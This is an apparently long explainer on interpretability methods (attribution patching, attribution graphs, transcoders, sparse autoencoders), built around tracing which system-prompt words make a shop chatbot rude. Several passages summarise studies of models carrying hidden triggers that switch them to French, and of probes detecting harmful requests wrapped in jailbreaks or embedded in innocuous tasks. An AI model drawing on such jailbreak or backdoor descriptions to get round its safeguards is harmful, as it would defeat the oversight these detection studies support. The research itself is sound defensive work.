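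The shop's system prompt is like a template because its tokens are the same in every conversation. The developer could collect 35 pairs of rude and polite replies to different questions and average each token's score over the pairs. The activations on the system prompt would stay the same, so she would be averaging only the gradients. That should remove much of the noise caused by the wording of particular replies while still giving a separate score for "blunt".

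In Marks and colleagues' grammar experiments, the positions of features show that a word can affect the output partly through features on later tokens. After a phrase like "The girls that the teacher sees", the model has to choose between "have" and "has". Some features detect that "girls" is plural and directly make "have" more likely. The model also carries this information to the end of the clause, using features that detect where the clause ends. In a small Pythia model, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because the 100 nodes include reconstruction errors, each of which can contain a great deal of information.

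Their second experiment did not need the positions. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and removed them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its answers matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that scores of this kind can find an unwanted cause, even though the researchers summed the effects over all positions. They could repair the classifier without knowing which words were responsible because they could edit its internals, whereas the shop's developer may only be able to edit the prompt.

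Reading features only at the last token, as in the study of Llama and Qwen, would miss some that affect the output. Guo and colleagues examined features chosen by an activity-based method in GPT-2 and two Gemma models. For 29% to 37% of them, activity at the last token predicted little or no effect, but the gradient showed a noticeable one. Almost none of these features were active on that token, so their influence came from earlier in the prompt.

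### How well the estimates match real ablations

Researchers have checked first-order scores by running the ablations that the scores are meant to predict. In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimated and real effects of ablating connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large on average.

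Effects seem to be easier to estimate for features. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for features in most of the model but too small in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps instead. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, on sentences where the model has to name the right person. The correlation between estimated and real effects was at least 0.9996.

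The same paper found much larger errors for attention heads and other large components. For the five components that mattered most in each test, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect, but the estimate ranked it 27th. Estimates are probably more accurate for features because removing one feature usually changes an activation much less than replacing a head's whole output. The main error in a first-order estimate grows with the square of the change, so halving the change reduces the error to about a quarter.

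Guo and colleagues ran a broader test on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks that included naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They removed one feature at a time from every token except the first and measured the change in the answer's log-probability. When removing a feature had any effect, the estimate had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time. The estimate's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. A developer with a model like Gemma could therefore trust an estimate's sign more than its rank.

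The estimates get worse as the intervention gets stronger. In 28 model-task combinations, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature that attribution ranked first also had the largest steering effect. With small steps, it always did. When they added each feature at the highest strength it had reached in their data, the top-ranked feature had the largest effect in 16 combinations. At five times that strength, it did in only 5, close to the 3 expected by chance. If steering very strongly with a high-scoring feature has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the score was wrong.

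These tests all measured short answers, usually a single word. An insulting paragraph has many tokens, each with its own gradient, and small errors could add up or cancel out. OpenAI's case studies used whole replies, but they tested the features by steering rather than by checking the size of the estimates. Repeating Guo and colleagues' test on replies of ordinary length would be useful.

### When later layers compensate

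An accurate estimate of an ablation's effect can still be misleading if the ablation understates the feature's role. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer partly made up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found imperfect, noisy self-repair in several models and across the whole range of text used in pretraining.

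Attention can produce self-repair without any special mechanism. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head that divides its weight equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Since the weights must add up to one, a head that stops attending to one token gives all the weight to the other. Its output stays the same, and the gradient is also zero. In the shop's prompt, a head might attend to both "blunt" and "guard" and copy the same hostile tone from each. The features that drew its attention to either word would then score close to zero.

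Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at a prisoner, stopping either one doesn't save him, so each seems innocent when tested alone. The same problem arises when two sentences in the prompt are each enough to cause the rudeness, but here it occurs inside the model. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores at once, partly by flattening the attention weights before calculating their gradients. GIM achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution for single components in 12 of 13 tests. These results are compatible because GIM is meant to estimate the effect of removing several components together.

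If the developer wants to know how much less likely the insult would be without one feature, compensation is part of the correct answer. But it could make her miss two features that duplicate each other when she wants a list of everything in the prompt that encouraged the insult. Removing groups of similar features would be a reasonable check for this.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a newer explanation of compensation. It studied four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how the contributions of later neurons and directions responded. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. These 52 were already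 opposing the signal before the researchers changed it, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, which looked like repair.

If this account is right, no backup has to switch on when a feature is removed, so a gradient from the unmodified model would already include most of the compensation. That may be one reason first-order scores predict the effects of ablations as well as they do. But apart from a smaller test on GPT-2, the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they were linked to words about truth or falsehood.

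Opposing effects can still distort the estimate when they nearly cancel. Suppose a feature raises the insult's log-probability by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a real effect of 1. If the estimate of the second part is 10% too large, the total comes out at 0.1, and a feature that matters looks irrelevant. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of this kind and proposes repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute scores. A single cancellation can then no longer hide a feature, but a model with 80 layers needs 80 backward passes.

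### Checking and correcting the scores

The most dependable correction is to use the scores only to choose candidates. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with the highest score and running the real intervention on each candidate in turn. The shop's developer could ablate each of the top 20 feature-token pairs separately, which takes 20 forward passes for one logged reply. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover a feature whose score was wrongly close to zero. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues suggest ablating random groups of the remaining candidates.

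*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that answer in French when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, so the responsible words are already known. In one model with 8 billion parameters, three features had attribution scores in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts tested. Even so, the paper also treats such rankings only as supporting evidence, alongside ablation and steering.

Zhang and Wang try to predict which scores are wrong. If an ablation changes the activation by $v$, its effect on the output is approximately

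$$g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Ordinary attribution keeps only the first term. The second takes one more backward pass per component, and it reduced the average error for features in GPT-2 by more than 80%. Comparing the sizes of the two terms also gives a warning. If the second is nearly as large as the first, the original score could be badly wrong or have the wrong sign. With a fairly strict threshold, this warning caught 89% of the scores in one model that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the scores it flagged were that inaccurate. On one task, a single correction more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

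*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) relies on a few components accounting for most of the error, and on each one's error being similar across prompts for the same task. The method measures those few components exactly and uses the results to correct the others. This might suit the shop, where every conversation starts with the same system prompt.

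Even with these corrections, the developer still needs to know which earlier features produced the contempt feature on the marker to find the words behind a high score there. First-order estimates can be much less accurate for one feature's effect on another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied small Pythia models with SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features per token, such as the 16 strongest. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. Ordinary estimates miss this because they assume the same features stay active.

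Li's correction adds the predicted changes to every feature, including those that were off, and then selects the strongest again. In one pair of layers, this reduced the typical error in the predicted feature strengths from 74% to 12%. But the corrected strengths gave worse predictions of the model's choice of verb, because the features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred.

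## Tracing features back to the words with attribution graphs

If the contempt feature scores highest on the marker before the reply, the bicycle shop's developer still has to find which words made it active there. An attribution graph traces this for a single prompt. The diagram runs from the prompt's tokens, through the features active at each token and layer, to one token of the output. Each connection has a number showing how much one feature contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes the method in detail.

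### Replacing neurons with features

The feed-forward layer is the part of a layer that works on each token position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, and how each one responds to a change in one feature depends on everything else in the activation. This makes it hard to say how much a feature before the feed-forward layer contributed to a feature after it. An SAE doesn't solve this, because it describes the activations between layers and not the calculation inside them.

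*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used a network called a transcoder. It takes the same input as a feed-forward layer and learns to predict that layer's output, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at once. The transcoder can then replace the feed-forward layer, with readable features in place of neurons.

If every layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through the model shows up as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one:

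$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of feed-forward layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that those features write into layer $\ell$. The Copenhagen chain then shrinks to a few features in the first layer.

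The largest of these transcoders had 10 million features for a research model with 18 layers, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. When the 18-layer model ran on features alone, its most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. The features alone are therefore a poor substitute for the model, so the method needs a correction for each prompt.

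### Making the contributions add up

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it once and then do the following:

1. Save the attention weights from that run and treat them as constants.
2. Do the same for normalisation, a step that rescales each activation by dividing it by a measure of its overall size.
3. Measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the feed-forward layer's real output, for every token and layer, and add it back as a constant.

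The differences in the last step appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node can contribute to features and to the output, but it has no label and nothing contributes to it, so any path traced back to one stops there.

With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature or output $t$ is

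$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays constant for this prompt. The strength of each active feature is the sum of the contributions that reach it. Inside the replacement this is exact, unlike the first-order estimates in the last section. The uncertainty is in whether the replacement works the way the real model does.

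A graph explains one output token, so the developer has to pick one. Suppose she picks "wasting", where the reply about wasting everyone's time turns rude. Here is an invented graph with two prompt tokens and two features:

| From | To | Contribution | Share of all contributions to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "guard" | distrust feature | 4 | 100% |
| "blunt" | contempt feature | 1 | 25% |
| distrust feature | contempt feature | 3 | 75% |
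| "blunt" | "wasting" | 2 | 20% |
| distrust feature | "wasting" | 2 | 20% |
| contempt feature | "wasting" | 6 | 60% |

To find a word's total, she multiplies the shares along each path from the word to the output, then adds up the paths. "Blunt" has a direct path worth 20% and a path through contempt worth 25% × 60%, or 15%, for a total of 35%. "Guard" has no direct path, but its path through distrust is worth 20%, and its path through distrust and then contempt is worth 75% × 60%, or 45%, for a total of 65%. Unlike the heat map, this graph shows that the warning about lying customers contributed more than the demand for bluntness, and that it did so by making the model distrustful.

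A real graph has far too many paths to list. Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix $M$ and calculate

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $M$ covers paths with one connection, $M^2$ covers paths with two, and so on. The row of $B$ for the output gives the total influence of every token, feature and error node.

Before calculating the shares, they usually replace negative contributions with their absolute values. If the word "insult" in the shop prompt's sentence forbidding insults contributed −2 to the contempt feature in the table, it would count for a third of that feature's input. The sentence would look like a major cause of the rudeness even though it was reducing it, so the developer has to check the signs of the connections as well as the totals.

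### Pruning the graph and testing it

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping only the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then reads the features' labels and groups similar features by hand, because no automatic grouping worked well enough.

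A finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of Texas to reach its original answer.

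Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed during the intervention too, which almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next feature will match the graph. The effects on later features and on the model's output are more informative. They also often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little, and for each test they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

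### The preschool student

A short case study by Isaac Kauvar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is the clearest example of a graph that links words in a system prompt to a strange answer. The system prompt was "You are a preschool student. Answer directly." The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups" and suggested playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or with "You are a graduate student", it correctly answered 3√3.

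In the graph, features for "preschool student" contribute to features for preschool-age children, although the prompt doesn't mention age or use the word "child". Those features contribute to others that are active when someone is role-playing a child, and the role-playing features strengthen features for "I don't know". So the model can answer "I don't know" to a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

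In the graph, a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also strengthens the same "I don't know" features. This feature isn't enough by itself to stop the model from answering, since the model answers when the system prompt describes a graduate student, even though the feature is active. The feature is inactive when the question is about the square root of 25, which the model answers as the preschooler.

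Kauvar tested the account by steering. Strengthening the difficulty feature on the question about 25 made the preschooler more likely to refuse. He also asked Haiku "How old are you?" without the preschool prompt. Haiku normally replies that it is Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, but after he strengthened one of the child features at every position, it said "I'm 5 years old!"

Both tests used questions other than the one about 27, so they show that the features can have these effects, but the evidence that the features caused the original answer comes mainly from the graph. Anthropic asks readers to treat results in these updates like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

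Someone could suspect the words "preschool student" without a graph, and confirm the suspicion in one run by changing them to "graduate student". The graph also shows that the refusal depends on the question's difficulty. Someone who tested only edits to the system prompt would conclude that the persona makes the model refuse mathematics, and might never try an easier question. The graph can also help identify other prompts that could go wrong in the same way. A persona that implies childhood without mentioning it, such as "You are in Mrs Patel's kindergarten class", would presumably activate the same features.

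### How much the graphs leave out

The published graphs show cases where the method worked, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. They also warn that the method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety. If the shop's graph contained no hostility features, the developer could conclude very little from that.

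Error nodes are a large part of the problem. The features did not reproduce about 11.5% of the feed-forward layers' output in the 18-layer model, by Ameisen and colleagues' measure, and 21.7% in Haiku. These errors add up along a path. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's words. The other 39% started at error nodes, so it couldn't be assigned to any word. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the words.

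This can change which word looks most important. If half of the input to the distrust feature in the shop's graph came from an error node, the total for "guard" would fall from 65% to 32.5%. That is slightly below the 35% for "blunt", so the developer would probably rewrite the wrong sentence first.

Unusual prompts, which are often the ones that need explaining, produce the largest errors. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it.

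Researchers from five organisations found similar problems when they reproduced the method on small open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama. Their joint review reports that the graphs generally made sense, but that error nodes often blocked the important paths. In its introduction, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath recommend treating the graphs as hypotheses to check by other means. The review also describes each graph as an "execution trace", a record of what the model did on one prompt, so a developer with 200 rude replies would need to compare many graphs to find a common cause.

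The graphs also show only active features. If the demand for bluntness worked by switching off a friendliness feature, that feature wouldn't appear in the graph. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score can detect this, because it compares each feature with its average level. Ameisen and colleagues find inactive features by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that are active for at least one of them.

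The main practical limit is the length of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand a graph even when the prompt has only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, an experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. The shop's system prompt is short enough for this, but a 400-word one would be much harder. Anthropic says that prompts of thousands of words will require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

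### Why the model looked at a word

Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. This is their most serious gap for someone trying to find which words caused a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". The first "Aunt" therefore gets hardly any credit for its part in the answer.

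The graph therefore has the same weakness as DePass. If "stay on your guard" makes the model rude by drawing its attention to "blunt", the graph attributes the rudeness to "blunt". Deleting "stay on your guard" and rerunning the model would reveal the phrase's effect, because the model would recalculate its attention weights.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions before turning the scores into weights. Write $\mathbf{x}_q$ for the activation at the position that receives information, called the query, and $\mathbf{x}_k$ for the activation at a position it might copy from, called the key. If an SAE has split both activations into features, the score also splits into a sum over pairs of features:

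$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W \mathbf{x}_k \approx \sum_{i,j} s_i\, s'_j\; \mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

$W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, $s_i$ and $s'_j$ are the features' strengths at the two positions, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are their directions. (The full sum also includes constant offsets and reconstruction errors.) Suppose a distrust feature has strength 3 on the marker before the reply, a bluntness feature has strength 2 on "blunt", and the last factor is 0.5. This pair then adds 3 to the score, and the developer would conclude that distrust led the model to attend to "blunt". With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 feature pairs for a single head and pair of positions, so people look at the largest terms.

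The extended method also records how much each head contributed to each connection. Information can take a very large number of routes through different heads between two distant layers, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer, which limits each connection to a single layer. Contributions through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders had solved.

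In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the "Sally" token, but only in the part of those heads that determines where they attend. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Another example shows what the original graphs could leave out. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the answer depends on features on "banana", but those features don't explain why the answers differ. They differ because one group of attention heads carries information from "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from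 "Yes" to "No".

The extended method still doesn't fully explain where a head looks, because the attention each position gets depends on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word because another word scored low, and a researcher has to search for such cases by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, it attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid how it had worked out which option was correct. All of their examples are short prompts with answers of about a word, so it is unclear how well the method would trace a rude paragraph back to a system prompt.

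Others have continued to study why attention heads attend to particular positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable components. HeadVis, a tool Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, shows what a head does across many texts, including which features affect which positions it attends to.

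### Shortcuts through the early layers

A graph can also be wrong about the steps between the words and the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training of cross-layer transcoders encourages this error. The paper uses a tiny network with a known mechanism. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them.

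A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. A graph made from it would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, although the real network needs its second layer to produce it.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. For each active feature, the penalty grows with the combined length of all the directions the feature writes. If one feature writes a direction of length 1 into each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing a direction of length 1 into one layer, would have a total length of 4. The transcoder can therefore reduce its penalty by using early features in place of later ones, whether or not the real model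 works that way.

Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders the contribution grew steadily from layer to layer.

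Graphs from the two kinds of transcoder can also explain the same output differently. Gemma completes a list of verbs in the MIT License, a standard software licence, with "sell". In the graph from separate transcoders, "sell" comes partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph has no such features, which makes the output look purely memorised. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model seems to use them. But nobody knows the model's full mechanism, so this case can't show which graph is more accurate.

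In the discussion of an earlier version, one reader objected that a single layer could solve the toy problem, so it might not matter that the transcoder did it in one step. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps. The same reader thought the transcoder might just have missed one feature in the licence example. Lange answered that the training penalty makes it more likely to miss features of this kind. The researchers suggest a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to, but a reader who had tried this on a Qwen model saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

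Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had already acknowledged that merging repeated steps into one feature could make the transcoder's mechanism differ from the model's. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy transcoder that diverges from a network computing absolute values. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually ablating the first feature. That is encouraging, but the ablations covered only a few layers at a time, and the agreement got worse further along. The joint review confirmed that cross-layer transcoders also tend to trace more of the influence back to the words, but a shortcut could raise that share, because errors have fewer places to enter on a shorter path.

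For the shop's developer, a shortcut might barely affect the totals for "blunt" and "guard", since the toy transcoder still traced its answers to the right inputs. It would be more likely to remove the distrust feature between "guard" and the insult from the graph, and she drew a graph instead of a heat map to see such intermediate steps. She could draw a second graph with separate transcoders for each layer. If distrust appears only in the second graph, she can subtract that feature from the real model and see whether the contempt feature gets weaker and the insult less likely.

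## The case against relying on learned features

Transcoders and SAEs only approximate parts of a model, so they can misrepresent how it works. Sceptics argue that a developer reading SAE features can't easily distinguish what the model is doing from the SAE's own errors, and that simpler tools often work as well.

Some of these sceptics had worked on SAEs for years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, but in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a series of negative results and wrote that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

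### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team reasoned that if SAEs are going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already be able to do something useful that other tools can't. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses every number in the activation.

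The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. Some of these prompts placed harmful text inside a harmless request, such as asking how many words the text contains. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random from the unfamiliar set, an ordinary linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could fit it, but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

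Smith and colleagues could not say why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts. The SAE's features may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case using only a few features would not keep those patterns out.

This adds to the case for training a probe when a developer already knows what she is looking for. It is weaker evidence about finding words, because the test only involved classifying whole prompts as harmful or not. A probe applied only to the marker at the end of the user's turn did about as well as one that used the highest score on any token. The bicycle shop's developer would still have to trace the probe's signal from that marker back to earlier words.

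### What the dictionary leaves out

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This reduced the score by only about 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, where the probe ranked 4 or 5 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of about 1 in 1,000. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for prompts unlike the training data, and a developer investigating a strange reply is often dealing with such a prompt.

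If a word's influence lies in the discarded part of the activation, the word looks blank on a heat map of features, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. She can reduce this risk by displaying the reconstruction error, the length of $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, on every token. If the error on "guard" is large, the absence of a hostility feature there is only weak evidence that the word was harmless.

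The lost information can greatly affect the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this seemed true, but that prediction errors are hard to convert into amounts of computation.

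The share of variance an SAE reconstructs is also a poor guide to whether its features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this artificial data.

### One concept in many features

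A larger dictionary often divides a concept into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting can reveal finer detail, but it also makes it easy to miss a cause.

Suppose the concept of contempt is active in 55 of 100 questions that got rude replies and in 22 of 100 that got polite ones. The shop's developer would notice a single feature with those counts. But if the dictionary has split contempt evenly into eleven features, each is active in only 5 of the first group and 2 of the second, which looks like chance. A heat map of any one feature would also highlight only some of the contemptuous words, and she might think the rest played no part. Grouping features that point in similar directions would help if she knew which ones to group.

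The narrower features may not have distinct meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports five coffee features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels that suggested different meanings, such as café culture or wine and coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on every term. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature most strongly. The terms for wine and coffee, which included "Pinot Noir", activated a feature for coffee-related experiences much more than the feature they were chosen for.

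### General features that switch off

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that is inactive on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. The penalty that makes SAEs sparse makes this more likely.

Suppose the shop's model represents suspicion as a hostility direction $\mathbf{h}$ plus a wariness direction $\mathbf{w}$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The SAE could represent suspicion with two features, one for hostility and one for wariness, each with strength 1. The penalty is then 2. Alternatively, it could use one suspicion feature:

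$$\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The fraction on the right is a direction of length 1, so this feature has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is also the total penalty. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours a dictionary in which the hostility feature is off whenever the suspicion feature is on.

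The activation on "stay on your guard" contains as much of $\mathbf{h}$ as it would on a plainly hostile word, but a heat map of the hostility feature would then be blank on the phrase, and the developer would conclude that it carries no hostility. A probe that measures $\mathbf{h}$ directly would give the phrase a score of 1, so the probe is more informative in this case, although it is the simpler tool.

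Smith and colleagues saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design that seems to reduce absorption considerably. Part of this problem may therefore be fixable, but it still affects people who read features from an older SAE.

### Features that miss their own concept

Absorption is one reason that a feature can be inactive on text it should respond to. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens for any reason. They call the measure sensitivity, and they calculated it as follows:

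1. Collect 15 snippets of text on which the feature is active.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them, without giving it the feature's label.
3. Record the share of the new texts on which the feature is active.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for the small Gemma 2 model. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its original snippets, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the language model's writing doesn't explain the failures.

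Most features did well, and 82 out of 1,347 is only about 6%. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out rare features and those that often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut short. A feature for an unusual kind of rudeness that builds up over a paragraph could have been left out for both reasons, so the figures are probably too optimistic for finding the words that caused unwanted behaviour.

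Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same decline. A developer who chooses a larger dictionary to get more specific labels should therefore expect more cases where a concept is present but its feature doesn't activate.

### Highlights with the wrong label

The opposite mistake is to trust a highlight because the feature's label fits. In layer 29 of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, labelled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A third, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so a feature like it would highlight nearly every word of the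 shop's prompt.

Some features also have an extremely high reading on the marker at the start of the text. A feature for monetary values reached 156 there and nowhere else. This can distort a display that shows each reading as a percentage of the feature's maximum. If the feature's strongest reading on real words were 3, the display would show it as 2%, and the developer would ignore it.

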